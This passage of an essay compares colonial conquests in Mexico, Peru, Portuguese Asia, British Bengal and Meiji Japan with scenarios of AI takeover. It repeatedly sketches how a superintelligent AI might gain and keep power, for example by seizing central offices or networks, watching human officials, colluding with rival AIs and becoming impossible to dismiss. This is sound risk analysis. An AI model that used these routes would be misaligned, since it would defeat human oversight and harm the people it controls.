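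Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without help from disease, and that even if an epidemic had cut an empire's strength by nine tenths, a tiny force would still have beaten a vastly larger one. But he added a caveat to the essay, limiting its conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct.

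The timing is evidence against Barnett's view, at least for Mexico. Smallpox reached the valley eighteen months after Cortés landed. By then he had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital and probably taken its ruler hostage. The death toll in the first year was also closer to 40% than 90%, and the disease killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs. Townsend says one can argue on these grounds that disease was not decisive.

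But the dates are also a problem for Kokotajlo, because the Spaniards lost the fight for Tenochtitlan before the epidemic and won it afterwards. The comparison is imperfect, since they also gained ships, fresh troops and a base at Texcoco in the same months. Still, even if both sides suffered equal losses from smallpox, it could have weakened the Aztecs more. It killed an Aztec ruler just when he needed to reassert his authority over subject cities, and those cities now had another side to join.

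Kokotajlo later put Cortés's chances of winning without disease at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%. That seems reasonable, but the caveat about disease still matters. If Cortés's chances were, say, 30% without the epidemic and 60% with it, he could have won either way, but the epidemic would have doubled his chances.

Kokotajlo's reading included William Prescott's history of the conquest, first published in 1843. Prescott focused on resourceful European heroes and gave Indigenous people secondary roles. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books and describes how historians have tried to move away from this approach. The books examine how different groups formed alliances, each for its own purposes. They do not attribute the outcome mainly to technology or disease, so they support neither Kokotajlo's explanation nor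 Barnett's.

Townsend disagrees with them about technology, which she considers the most important factor. She argues that Spanish weapons and ships kept the allies loyal. Her view fits Hassig's evidence that the allies supplied nearly all the soldiers, because in both accounts the alliance is what needs explaining. On this reading, the original caveat was sound but should cover political disruption as well as disease. The Aztecs were vulnerable even before anyone fell ill, because they ruled resentful subjects and had a hostile neighbour.

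### Rivalry among conquerors

Cortés had Spanish rivals for control of Mexico, which suggests a more hopeful argument. A would-be conqueror with rivals can't safely wait until it is sure of winning, because one of them may conquer the territory first. It may therefore attack too early and lose, which would also warn the defenders. Rivals may also fight each other, or the defenders may be able to play them off against each other. If several AI systems were competing for control, humans might get similar opportunities.

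Mexico offers some support for this. Cortés set out with 450 men and no permission, and the governor sent a force about twice as large after him, led by Narváez. The two Spanish armies fought each other in May 1520. Townsend writes that in almost every account except Cortés's own, Moctezuma's messengers brought the first news of Narváez's arrival, and that the Aztecs planned to take advantage of it.

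But the opening lasted only about five weeks, and the rivalry helped Cortés in the end. He absorbed Narváez's army, so even after his disastrous flight he had roughly as many Spaniards as he had landed with. Narváez's expedition also brought smallpox. And if Townsend's date for the arrest is right, the threat from Narváez drove Cortés to put Moctezuma in irons.

Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to divide the conquerors as they had divided the locals. He suggests that the conquerors were united in the ways that mattered. Narváez's soldiers presumably wanted much the same things as Cortés's, so they lost little by changing commanders. Competing AI systems might likewise find it easier to make deals with each other than with people, in which case their rivalry would give humans very little extra time.

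Townsend also doubts that beating Cortés would have saved the Aztecs for long, since some later expedition would have succeeded.

### Tlaxcala after 1521

Tlaxcala shows what a people can gain by siding with a rising power, but it lost some of its freedom before the war was over. In 1521 the Spaniards accused Xicotencatl, a Tlaxcalan leader, of desertion and hanged him. Hassig thinks he was probably going home for the farming season, as armies in the region normally did, and that Cortés used him as a warning to other allies.

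After the war the Tlaxcalans asked the Spanish Crown to exempt them from tribute in return for their military help. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes two surviving sheets of the painted book in which they made the request. They never fully escaped tribute, and for much of the sixteenth century they owed the Crown a yearly payment in maize. But they won other privileges that most Indigenous communities lacked. In 1535 the king promised that Tlaxcala would always remain directly under the Crown, which protected it from being handed to a private Spanish lord. Tlaxcala also kept an Indigenous governor and council. In 1591 some 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle the northern frontier in exchange for noble status, freedom from tribute, and the right to ride horses and carry arms.

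Some of these privileges lasted, with interruptions, until Spanish rule ended in 1821. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. This is fair regarding Tlaxcala's independence, which it never recovered, but it leaves out nearly three centuries of limited self-government. Epidemics killed most Tlaxcalans within a century of the conquest.

Spain had continuing reasons to keep part of the bargain. It needed Indigenous soldiers for later conquests and loyal settlers for its frontiers, and it profited from the tribute and labour of the people it ruled. The Crown also wanted to limit the power of Spanish settlers, so Tlaxcalans could appeal to the king against them. People who helped a superintelligent AI to power would similarly need to remain useful to it or have someone to appeal to. They probably couldn't count on either if the AI did nearly everything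 better than they could.

The Spanish were the weaker party when Tlaxcala sided with them. Tlaxcala could have wiped out the expedition in September 1519, and in July 1520 it sheltered fewer than 500 wounded men. It was best placed to bargain at those two moments, but because of the commitment problem it couldn't rely on any promise it obtained then.

The alliance was still a reasonable choice for Tlaxcala, which was losing a war. Dyck reports the historian Stefan Rinke's view that life improved briefly for some of the peoples who helped overthrow the Aztecs. But the alliance was a disaster for the Indigenous peoples of Mexico as a whole. Tlaxcala did better than most of its neighbours by helping the Spaniards, who could not have conquered any of them in 1521 without that help.

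## Peru, 1532–1572: capture of the ruler and treaties with a surviving Inca state

After Spain's famous capture of the Inca ruler, part of the royal family kept an independent state in the mountains from 1536 to 1572. Spain signed a treaty with this state six years before destroying it. Short accounts of the conquest of Peru often end soon after the capture.

The Inca Empire covered most of the Andes. Its emperor Huayna Capac died between 1524 and 1528, and two of his sons fought over the succession. Huascar ruled in the capital, Cusco, while Atahualpa commanded the northern frontier army around Quito. Atahualpa's generals had just won the war and captured Huascar when Francisco Pizarro reached the highlands in November 1532. Pizarro had 168 men with him, according to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*. Kokotajlo pairs him with Cortés because his force was so small.

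### The ambush at Cajamarca

*Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey 2019) describes the Spanish attack at Cajamarca as the violent betrayal of a negotiation, though people often call it a battle. On 15 November Pizarro's horsemen visited Atahualpa's camp, a few miles outside the town, with gifts and an offer to fight his enemies. Atahualpa gave them maize beer, which to the Incas made the strangers his subjects, and agreed to meet Pizarro the next day. Meanwhile the Spaniards in the town put their cannon on a platform in the plaza and hid horsemen in the surrounding buildings.

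Atahualpa arrived late the next afternoon on a litter. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Incas* gives him an escort of four military squadrons. Covey says his bodyguard came unarmed, though some followers carried slings, and his veteran troops were not with him. A friar showed him a religious book. When Atahualpa rejected it, the Spaniards opened fire, charged, and hacked at the litter-bearers until the litter fell. Pizarro dragged Atahualpa to safety while the other Spaniards massacred everyone who couldn't get out of the plaza.

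Europeans regularly held noble prisoners for ransom, and Spanish troops had captured the king of France seven years earlier. Atahualpa offered to fill a large room with gold and two more with silver. The Spaniards let him keep his court and go on giving orders. EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* describes how, during his captivity, one group of Spaniards looted the great shrine at Pachacamac, near modern Lima, and another travelled to Cusco. Atahualpa had delivered the ransom by June 1533. Pizarro then accused him of plotting an attack, on very little evidence, and had him strangled on 26 July.

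Holding Atahualpa kept the Spaniards safe for eight months, though they were surrounded by a hostile army. This was probably because his generals still obeyed him, and he wanted them to stay away in case an attack led the Spaniards to kill him. The generals also had no obvious replacement for him, since his own men had murdered Huascar. But his capture restrained only one side of a civil war. Huascar's supporters and the peoples Atahualpa had punished were glad he was a prisoner, and several came to Cajamarca to make alliances.

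Capturing a ruler is not always enough to control his people. The Aztecs rose against the Spaniards while Moctezuma was still their captive. Covey adds that Pizarro already knew many Incas didn't recognise Atahualpa as emperor, and that he chose another Inca prince for the throne as soon as Atahualpa was dead. The office was more useful to Pizarro than Atahualpa himself, because its holder could give orders that people across the empire would obey. An AI that wanted to control a modern state might do so in a similar way if all the state's decisions passed through a few offices or communication systems. A state with several centres that could act independently would be harder to take over this way.

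### Weapons and allies on the road to Cusco

Pizarro had only about a dozen guns, which were slow to load. *The Conquest of the Incas*, an extract from Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), gives far more credit to steel swords, lances and armour. Inca clubs could wound a Spaniard but rarely killed one, and quilted Inca armour did not protect against steel. Restall also ranks the sword above the gun and the horse, though *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, argues that he underrates the mounted lancer.

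These advantages explain how a few Spaniards could beat many more Incas in an open field, but not how they found food or knew what was over the next mountain pass. Mikecz (2026), in *Re-Visualizing History*, looks at the march from Cajamarca to Cusco between August and November 1533. Spanish eyewitnesses wrote almost entirely about the 300 to 500 Spaniards who took part. Mikecz estimates that more than 10,000 Andeans, Central Americans and Africans went with them, some as allies and others as servants or slaves.

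Nobody counted these people at the time, so the estimate relies on indirect evidence. For instance, the Spaniards recorded at least 17,000 kilograms of gold and silver, which would have taken about 1,000 porters to carry. The Wanka people of the central Andes later testified that they had supplied several thousand porters and fighters. They wanted credit for this service and may have exaggerated it, but the general picture is convincing. Pizarro lost only five or six Spaniards on the whole march, which Mikecz describes as closer to an escorted journey than an invasion.

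### Manco Inca, from client ruler to rebel

Pizarro's first choice as emperor, Tupac Huallpa, died on the road. His second, Manco Inca, was another son of Huayna Capac and escorted the Spaniards into Cusco in late 1533. Manco had his own reasons for working with the Spaniards, who by 1534 had helped him drive what remained of Atahualpa's armies back towards Quito.

As a puppet ruler, Manco gave the Spaniards an administration they couldn't have built themselves, but he also had the authority to raise an army. By most accounts Pizarro's brothers then jailed him and extorted gold from him, and in 1536 he rebelled. According to HistoryNet, he assembled his troops in secret, and neither the Spaniards nor their Indigenous spies noticed until the rebellion was under way. An AI that ruled through human officials would run a similar risk as long as they could organise without its knowledge, though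 a superintelligent AI would probably be much better at detecting this than Pizarro's brothers were.

Manco besieged Cusco. The city's defenders were 196 Spaniards and their Indigenous allies, who numbered about 500 according to HistoryNet and thousands according to Mikecz. The Incas shot flaming arrows into the city. They also blocked and flooded the streets and dug holes in them, which forced the Spaniards to dismount. Pizarro sent five relief expeditions from Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast. Other Inca armies wiped out the first four, chased the leader of the fifth back to Lima, and then besieged Lima as well.

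Historians disagree about why Spanish columns did so badly in 1536 after an easy march in 1533. John Hemming, whom Mikecz quotes, thought the steep central Andes cancelled out the Spaniards' advantage in horses and weapons. Mikecz objects that the Incas caught some of the 1536 columns on the same roads that Pizarro had used safely. In Mikecz's view, the main change was that many of the people along those roads had switched sides. They had fed the Spaniards and scouted for them in 1533, and without their help in 1536 the Spaniards didn't know what lay ahead.

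Mikecz also criticises military historians, including John Guilmartin, who stress how slowly the Incas developed tactics against cavalry. That criticism seems fair for 1536, but by then the Incas had had more than three years to watch horses in action, so better tactics probably explain part of the difference. The comparison is still unusually informative because the terrain and the Spanish weapons were much the same in both years. With horses and steel, the Spanish could hold a city but couldn't get a small column through mountains full of enemies.

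Cartwright (2022), in *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7*, credits the Spanish defence of Cusco to cavalry and reinforcements from other parts of the Americas. Manco's relatives and officers were also divided, and his brother Paullu and his general Pascac used their power to protect the Spanish colony. Manco withdrew into the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, northwest of Cusco.

### The Inca state at Vilcabamba

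Spaniards pursued Manco into Vilcabamba twice, the second time in 1539, with Indigenous allies both times. They looted the town of Vitcos and killed Manco's principal wife, but never caught him. He raided the road between Cusco and Lima so often that the Spaniards founded a town to protect it. *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire*, the main source here for the state's later history, also describes Spanish factions fighting for control of Peru. One faction killed Francisco Pizarro in 1541. Pizarro's half-brother Gonzalo rebelled against the king in 1546 and killed the viceroy, the king's governor in Peru.

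This division among the Spaniards helped Vilcabamba survive, but it also led to Manco's death. In 1544 or 1545 he sheltered a few Spaniards from the losing side of a rebellion. They stabbed him during a throwing game, hoping the murder would earn them a pardon from the authorities. Manco's people killed them all before they could leave the province, and a Spanish envoy saw their heads still on stakes twenty years later.

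Spain then negotiated for years with Manco's heir, Sayri Tupac, who left Vilcabamba in 1557 in exchange for Yucay, a rich royal estate near Cusco that as many as 2,000 resettled people had once maintained. He accepted baptism and died around 1560. But his half-brother Titu Cusi had stayed in Vilcabamba, and the deal did not cover him. Spain still did not control the Inca state and had to start again.

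The next talks show how little the two sides trusted each other. In June 1565 Titu Cusi met the Spanish judge Juan de Matienzo at the Chuquichaca bridge, on the border of Vilcabamba. They spoke alone and armed. The bridge had been rebuilt for the meeting and was dismantled as the parties left. The terms they outlined led to the Treaty of Acobamba in August 1566.

| Main terms | What happened |
|---|---|
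| Titu Cusi accepts Spanish rule and a Spanish overseer | A Spaniard received the post, but Titu Cusi stayed in Vilcabamba as ruler |
| He becomes a Christian and admits missionaries | He took baptism in 1568, and two friars built churches |
| The Crown pardons him | Spain did not attack him again before his death |
| His son marries Sayri Tupac's daughter Beatriz, heiress to Yucay | The marriage never took place |

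Historians disagree about whether Titu Cusi was playing for time or seriously seeking the best terms available, and he could have been doing both. He kept most of the treaty's religious terms even when they caused trouble. When the two friars burned down an important Inca shrine in 1570, he expelled only one of them. But he showed no eagerness to leave Vilcabamba, where he could at least make an attack difficult, and his family's history gave him good reason to stay. The Spanish had executed Atahualpa after he paid his ransom, Spanish guests had murdered Manco, and Sayri Tupac had died within about three years of moving to Spanish territory.

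### Why Spain negotiated and why it stopped

Spain probably negotiated for so long mainly because the surviving Inca state was hard to conquer. Two expeditions had failed to catch Manco, and until the late 1540s the Spaniards were often fighting each other.

Spanish law also favoured a settlement. Pizarro's contract with the Crown required him to seek out native rulers peacefully, though he repeatedly broke its terms. Spanish theologians recognised "natural lords", rulers whose authority over their peoples was legitimate. *Were the Incas Natural Lords of Peru?* (Hoyt, 2021) notes that Titu Cusi opened his own history of the conquest by claiming this status for his family. In 1571 the new viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, still had royal orders to bring the Inca out of Vilcabamba in peace and pardon him, according to *A Narrative of what took place in the City of Cuzco* (1908), a translation of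 a friar's account.

Titu Cusi fell ill and died around this time. His followers suspected poison and killed his secretary and the remaining friar. Contact with Cusco stopped, and Toledo did not know why. Incas turned back his first messengers and killed his next envoy, Atilano de Anaya. Toledo declared a war of "fire and blood".

Toledo therefore abandoned the treaty over a real grievance. But Manco's raids had done far more damage than the death of one envoy, and Spain had still offered terms to his sons. By 1572 the Spanish civil wars were over and an attack looked much easier. Toledo's army included many sons of Spanish men and Inca noblewomen, as well as Cañari and Chachapoya fighters, who later received tax exemptions for their help. An informant revealed the Inca ambush on a ridge where Manco's men had fought the Spaniards in 1539.

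On 24 June 1572 several hundred Spaniards and their allies entered the town of Vilcabamba, which its people had burned the night before. Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa, a historian who denied that the Incas were natural lords, was among the first to enter. The Spaniards searched the forest until they found the last ruler, Tupac Amaru, travelling slowly with his pregnant wife. Toledo had Tupac Amaru beheaded in Cusco on 24 September, three days after the captive arrived there. On the day of the execution, Toledo gave Beatriz in marriage to the officer who had captured Tupac Amaru, so the estate that the treaty had set aside for an Inca prince went to a Spaniard.

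The treaty had lasted six years. No court or foreign power could have made Spain keep it, and its terms depended on the trouble Vilcabamba could still cause. This is a less dramatic example of the commitment problem than sudden war. The Incas got some years of self-rule while conquest looked difficult, and an unenforceable promise of more. Humans might get a similar bargain from an AI that still had a lot to lose from conflict, but the AI's good behaviour in those years would not be evidence that the bargain was permanent.

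### Living under labour-seeking rule

Outside Vilcabamba, most Andeans lived under Spanish rule from the 1530s, and the Spaniards mainly wanted their labour. The Crown rewarded conquerors with encomiendas, which gave them the right to collect tribute and labour from the people of an area but not ownership of the land. Encomienda holders fought civil wars over these grants, and the Crown began to dismantle the system in the 1570s.

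The population collapsed in the same decades, mostly from epidemics, though Spanish officials also blamed the encomienda holders for taking too much tribute. Spanish counts from the 1570s are a fairly good guide to how many people were left, but the number before the conquest is very uncertain. Noble David Cook's 1981 study put the population of present-day Peru at about 9 million in 1520 and 1.3 million in 1570, a fall of 86%. Other scholars' starting figures range from about 3 million to 15 million, which would mean a fall of between 57% and 91%.

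Fewer workers meant higher wages and less silver. Toledo responded with the mita, a labour draft that began in 1573, the year after he destroyed Vilcabamba. According to Dell (2010), *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, more than 200 Indigenous communities had to send one seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. The quotas for Potosí and Huancavelica totalled 17,461 men. Some walked as far as 1,000 kilometres each way, to mines more than 4,000 metres above sea level, for wages well below what they needed to live on. A community that sent too few men had to pay for hired workers instead.

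The rules contained limits. Toledo's inspectors tried to work out how much tribute each group could pay without starving, and the Crown knew that earlier mining ventures had wiped out much of the Caribbean's population. The Crown also protected communal farmland in the mita districts, partly because the conscripts could not have lived on their wages without it. Even so, many men fled their communities, and a church census of 1689 shows 22% fewer men per woman in the mita districts.

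Dell's main question is whether the mita still affects people's lives. To answer it, Dell compares districts close to a stretch of the mita boundary in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up are nearly the same on both sides. Comparing all mita districts with the rest of Peru wouldn't work, because the Spaniards chose highland areas near the mines, which might have been poorer anyway. Only districts on one side of the boundary had to send a seventh of their men. Tribute records from 1572 show no significant difference in prosperity across the line before the draft began. A sharp difference at the line today is therefore probably an effect of the mita.

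Household consumption in 2001 was about 25% lower on the mita side. Children there were about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth, in a region where 40% of children were stunted. The height result is firmer, with data on more than 100,000 children. The main consumption estimates range from 19% to 29%, but the ones that allow most flexibly for location are too imprecise to rule out no effect, because the survey covered few districts. Both sides of the line were under Spanish rule, so these figures measure only the lasting harm from the mita labour draft, not the effects of the rest of the conquest.

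Dell attributes much of the gap to land ownership. Large private estates (haciendas) grew up mainly outside the mita area, because the Crown didn't want landowners competing with the mines for workers. Hacienda owners also exploited their labourers, but they kept the state's recruiters away and later lobbied successfully for roads, which small farmers still use. Mita districts have fewer roads and more subsistence farmers. Dell presents the link from estates to roads as a hypothesis, but it is well documented that mita districts had fewer estates.

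The communal land in the mita districts was safe only while the state needed conscripts. The mita ended in 1812, when the silver was running out. Soon afterwards, the government of independent Peru abolished communal tenure without giving peasants enforceable titles, and outsiders seized much of their land.

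## Asia: Portuguese ports, British rule in Bengal and Japanese independence

Europeans reached India by sea two decades before Cortés landed in Mexico, but conquered none of Asia's large states for another 250 years. Portugal seized ports and rarely expanded beyond them. The English East India Company traded in Bengal for about a century before it took over the government. Japan accepted humiliating treaties in the 1850s but stayed independent, and regained legal equality with the Western powers by 1899.

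### What ships and guns won for Portugal

Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498. Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's Asian possessions from 1509 to 1515, captured Goa on India's west coast in 1510, Malacca on the strait leading to China in 1511, and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf in 1515. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers.

According to Sharman's *Gunboat Diplomacy*, Portuguese ships had three advantages over their opponents. They carried cannon heavy enough to sink a ship, while Asian crews mostly used smaller guns to kill people on deck. Portuguese hulls were strong enough to survive the rough North Atlantic, so small guns did them little harm. The ships could also sail closer to the wind, so a captain could fire from a distance and keep the enemy from coming alongside.

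Portugal made money from this superiority by selling passes to merchant ships, and its captains might plunder or sink any ship that sailed without one. The historian Michael Pearson, whom Sharman quotes, calls this a protection racket, because Portugal itself had created the danger the passes protected against. By 1518 the Portuguese king was earning more from spices than from all of Portugal, though he never had enough ships to enforce the pass system across the whole ocean.

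### Why Portuguese control stopped near the coast

Portuguese troops could win on land, but they were much less dependable there than at sea. De Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, describes a fort near Goa that the Sultan of Bijapur's men had taken while Albuquerque was away. In 1512 Albuquerque bombarded it from his ships, but the walls held. He won only after landing pikemen and gunners who had trained together in formations from the Italian wars.

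By the 1540s such victories were harder to repeat. In 1547 Governor João de Castro landed near Broach, in Gujarat, with about 1,800 men and faced the sultan's 5,000, who had cannon and war elephants. The Gujaratis retreated. Castro's men chased them until he realised that the sultan was luring them away from their boats, and he ordered them back to the river. The sultan wouldn't attack there, so both armies eventually left without a battle.

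Asian states were also acquiring European weapons. Chinese officers copied captured Portuguese guns and used them to help defeat a Portuguese fleet in 1522. In 1546 a Portuguese official complained that smugglers had sold Portuguese artillery to kingdoms around Cochin, where he had identified more than 130 cannon by the royal arms on them. De Jesus concludes that if Portugal ever had general military superiority, it was in the first decades of the century.

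### Sharman and Kokotajlo on the same events

Kokotajlo's third precedent for an AI takeover is Albuquerque, who had no help from an epidemic or a civil war and whose opponents also had gunpowder. Kokotajlo adds that Albuquerque fought many of his battles on land, so better ships can't fully explain his success.

But Kokotajlo overstates what Albuquerque achieved. Albuquerque planned to hold the strategic ports so that nobody else could trade through them, and Kokotajlo writes that he had completed this plan by 1513. But Albuquerque failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, that year, and he didn't capture Hormuz until 1515. Portugal never closed the Red Sea route. From the 1530s the sultans of Aceh, in Sumatra, revived their pepper trade with Ottoman help.

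The political scientist J. C. Sharman offers nearly the opposite interpretation of the same events. *Empires of the Weak* (2019) argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in Asia before the late eighteenth century. They succeeded by finding local partners, deferring to the great land empires, and taking control of seas that those empires didn't much want. The New York Journal of Books review of the book describes this strategy as having to "go along to get along". Sharman's earlier article *Myths of military revolution* puts more weight on deference than on alliances.

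The places Portugal took fit this account fairly well. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* notes that Portugal seized its main bases from small and weak states, and got Macao from China through bribery and negotiation. Asian empires could also have built large navies. The Ming dynasty sent fleets carrying up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, then stopped. One Gujarati ruler dismissed wars at sea as "merchants' affairs".

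Sharman probably makes Asian rulers sound too indifferent, though. De Jesus cites recent research showing that sultans welcomed merchants and looked after them, and Castro's 1547 campaign was partly meant to stop Gujarat from building a fleet. The naval advantage also gave Portugal more than a string of ports. The Portuguese fort at Diu survived two long sieges because ships could keep supplying it.

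Sharman better explains the shape of Portugal's empire. Kokotajlo is right that a small force can seize valuable positions from much richer societies, but holding a port is very different from ruling the country behind it. Similarly, an AI with a large lead in software might gain control of computer networks and still need people to run mines, farms and power stations.

New technology can remove that kind of limit. Ocean-going sailing ships were of little use in rivers and shallow water, but steam gunboats worked well there, and Britain used them against China in the Opium War of 1839–1842, more than three centuries after da Gama. An AI's dependence on human workers would likewise protect humans only until it had machines that could replace them.

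### The East India Company before Plassey

Merchants founded the East India Company in 1600, and it gradually acquired the right to raise armies, make treaties and administer territory. It first tried to use force against a large Indian state in the late 1680s, when the financier Sir Josiah Child led it into a war with the Mughal Empire. The Company lost, and had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again (*Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*, History Today). This illustrates the deference Sharman describes.

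The Mughal Empire then weakened from within. After Emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, the governors of Bengal, called nawabs, became effectively independent. In 1717 a later emperor exempted the Company from customs duties in Bengal in exchange for 3,000 rupees a year. Company employees extended the exemption to their private trade and sold duty-free passes to Indian merchants, so the nawabs lost revenue.

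A new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, objected to this and to the Company's fortifications, and captured its base at Calcutta in June 1756. Robert Clive brought troops from Madras and retook the city in January 1757. In March he captured the French base at Chandernagore, which removed the European power most likely to help the nawab.

Siraj had meanwhile made enemies at his own court, including the Jagat Seths, the leading bankers in Bengal, and Mir Jafar, a senior commander. They wanted a different nawab, and in a secret agreement Mir Jafar promised the Company very large payments if its army put him on the throne. On 23 June Clive's 3,000 men, about two thirds of them Indian, met an army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey. Most of that army stood aside because its commanders were in the plot, and Clive lost only about 20 men. The Company received about £2.5 million and Clive personally received £234,000.

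### How a trading partner became the government

Mir Jafar and the bankers probably thought they were hiring soldiers to settle a quarrel at court. The bill was too large for Mir Jafar to pay, so in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over the taxes of three districts.

Mir Qasim tried to make Bengal independent again. He moved his capital further from Calcutta, trained troops in European methods, and in 1763 abolished customs duties for all merchants. Indian traders could then compete with the Company's employees on equal terms, and the Company went to war. It put Mir Jafar back on the throne, and at Buxar in 1764 it defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. The next year the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

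| Year | What the Company gained | Who could still resist it |
|---|---|---|
| 1717 | Duty-free trade | The nawab, whose army controlled Bengal |
| 1757 | A nawab who owed it his throne and a huge debt | Mir Jafar, who still had troops and most of the taxes |
| 1760 | The taxes of three districts | Mir Qasim, who was building a new army |
| 1765 | The taxes of all Bengal, Bihar and Orissa | Nobody in Bengal, though the nawab kept the courts and police in name |
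| 1772 | Tax collection under its own officers | Mainly the British Parliament |

The right to collect taxes in Bengal mattered more than either battle, because it made the Company's expansion pay for itself. The Company used the taxes to pay Indian soldiers, who could then win control of more taxes. Indian bankers lent to the Company because it had a large, regular income. For several years the Company left most of the tax collecting to Indian officials, because they knew who owed what. By the early nineteenth century its army had well over 150,000 men, nearly all of them Indian.

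Most of these people had sensible reasons for working with the Company, but the arrangement steadily weakened the bargaining power of their rulers and patrons. The Company had promised the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year in return for the *diwani*, but it stopped paying in the early 1770s. It cut the nawab's allowance from about 5.4 million rupees in 1765 to 1.6 million in 1772. Mir Qasim had the two heads of the Jagat Seth bank killed in 1763, and the bank lost much of its remaining business when the Company moved the treasury to Calcutta. In the 1790s the Company shut Indians out of nearly all its senior posts.

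*Precedents for the Unprecedented* treats the Company as a template for AI systems that people introduce to run trade or logistics and that end up in control "even without a single dramatic coup". The gradual transfer of tax collection and administration fits this well. But the Company's rise also involved a secret plot and two decisive battles, and it was never a purely commercial body that drifted into politics. It had tried war seventy years before Plassey, and in 1718 its governor in Bombay reasoned "if no naval force no trade".

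Bengal's rulers quickly lost the ability to dismiss the East India Company, which may be the more useful warning for anyone who relies on a powerful AI system. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal could still drive the Company out of Calcutta. Seven years later, a new nawab, Mir Qasim, removed its tax advantage, and that was enough to start a war, which he lost. An AI that already ran a country's tax system or armed forces would be similarly hard to dismiss, whatever its original contract allowed.

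### The famine of 1770

A ruler that lives on taxes has a stake in its subjects' future output, and so a reason to limit what it takes. This stake is called an encompassing interest. The East India Company had one in Bengal from 1765, but within five years Bengal suffered one of the worst famines in its history.

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and huge numbers of people starved the following year. Nobody had taken a census, so estimates of the death toll vary. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, judged that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. The common figure of ten million comes from his estimate. The historian Rajat Datta puts the toll closer to 1.2 million. The higher figure is probably too high because it applies the losses of the worst districts to the whole province.

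Drought started the famine, and historians disagree about how much the Company worsened it, but its tax policy certainly added to the hardship. Hastings reported that net collections in 1771 were higher than in 1768, before the famine, because officials had kept them up by force. One method was to make surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

The Company's interest in Bengal's future was real but weak. Its employees hoped to make a fortune and go home, its shareholders wanted dividends, and neither group would necessarily be worse off if the province was in ruins ten years later. So benefiting from human labour would give a superintelligent AI a strong reason to look after humans only if it cared about their output over a long period and had no quicker way of getting what it wanted.

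### Japan after 1853

Japan's rulers had restricted foreign contact since the 1630s, but Dutch traders at Nagasaki gave them regular news reports, which covered China's defeat in the Opium War. In 1852 the Dutch also warned them that an American squadron was coming. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and returned the next year with a larger fleet to sign a treaty.

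Further treaties in 1858 opened more ports to Americans and Europeans. They also let foreign consuls try their countries' citizens for crimes committed in Japan, and stopped Japan from setting its own import duties. They are called the "unequal treaties" because Japan got no matching rights abroad.

Two powerful Japanese domains, Satsuma and Choshu, at first resisted by force. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a British, French, Dutch and American fleet destroyed Choshu's coastal guns in 1864. Both domains concluded that they needed Western weapons. Satsuma secretly sent students to Britain in 1865. In 1868 the two domains led the overthrow of the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and formed a new government in the emperor's name.

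The new government abolished the domains in 1871, opened a railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. It employed about 500 foreign experts at a time in the mid-1870s, some on higher salaries than its own ministers, and replaced them as Japanese trainees qualified. It modelled its navy mainly on Britain's, and its army on France's and then Germany's.

Japan took longer to catch up in law. A delegation that visited the United States and Europe from 1871 to 1873 failed to get the treaties revised, and Western governments refused to give up their consular courts until Japan had legal codes they recognised. Japan adopted a constitution in 1889 and rewrote its laws. In July 1894 Britain agreed to end its consular courts in Japan from 1899, and the other powers followed. Japan's growing strength probably contributed to Britain's concession, but its victory over China can't have, because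 Britain signed days before that war began. Japan regained full control of its import duties in 1911.

By then Japan had become a colonial power itself. It imposed an unequal treaty on Korea in 1876, took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910.

### Was Japan exceptional?

Other states tried to modernise and failed. In southern India, Tipu Sultan of Mysore had European-trained infantry and excellent rockets, but the East India Company killed him and broke up his state in 1799. Muhammad Ali of Egypt built factories and a large modern army. In 1840 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia joined to force him out of Syria, and he then had to shrink his army. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. An estimate of a state's chance of catching up will be far too high if it is based on Japan alone.

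Japan was also lucky in what foreigners wanted from it. Perry wanted coal, trade and better treatment for shipwrecked sailors. Britain had a much bigger market in China and, in 1857, a rebellion to deal with in India. If a major power had been determined to take Japanese territory in the 1850s, the reforms might have come too late.

Siam, now Thailand, also stayed independent in the nineteenth century but industrialised far less than Japan, which makes it harder to attribute independence entirely to modernisation. According to Macmillan, Siam had been strong enough to expel the French in 1688. In the nineteenth century it reformed its government, but gave up large territories to Britain and France. It remained independent partly because both empires found it useful to have a neutral state between their colonies.

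### Could humans catch up with AI in the same way?

The knowledge Japan needed could be copied. A steam engine worked as well for a Japanese engineer as for a British one, and Japanese students could become as good as their teachers. Cannon had spread through Asia in the same way. *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel* describes how Oman's rulers and China's Zheng family adopted European guns and ships and used them to beat Europeans at sea.

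Humans can copy some of what an AI produces, such as a proof, a drug or a better battery, but not its speed of thought or its ability to run thousands of instances of itself. They could use other AI systems to keep up, as Japan used foreign experts, but Japan could send them home after a few years because it had trained people who were just as good. By definition, no amount of training would let humans replace a superintelligent AI at most intellectual work, so they would depend permanently on whichever systems were helping them.

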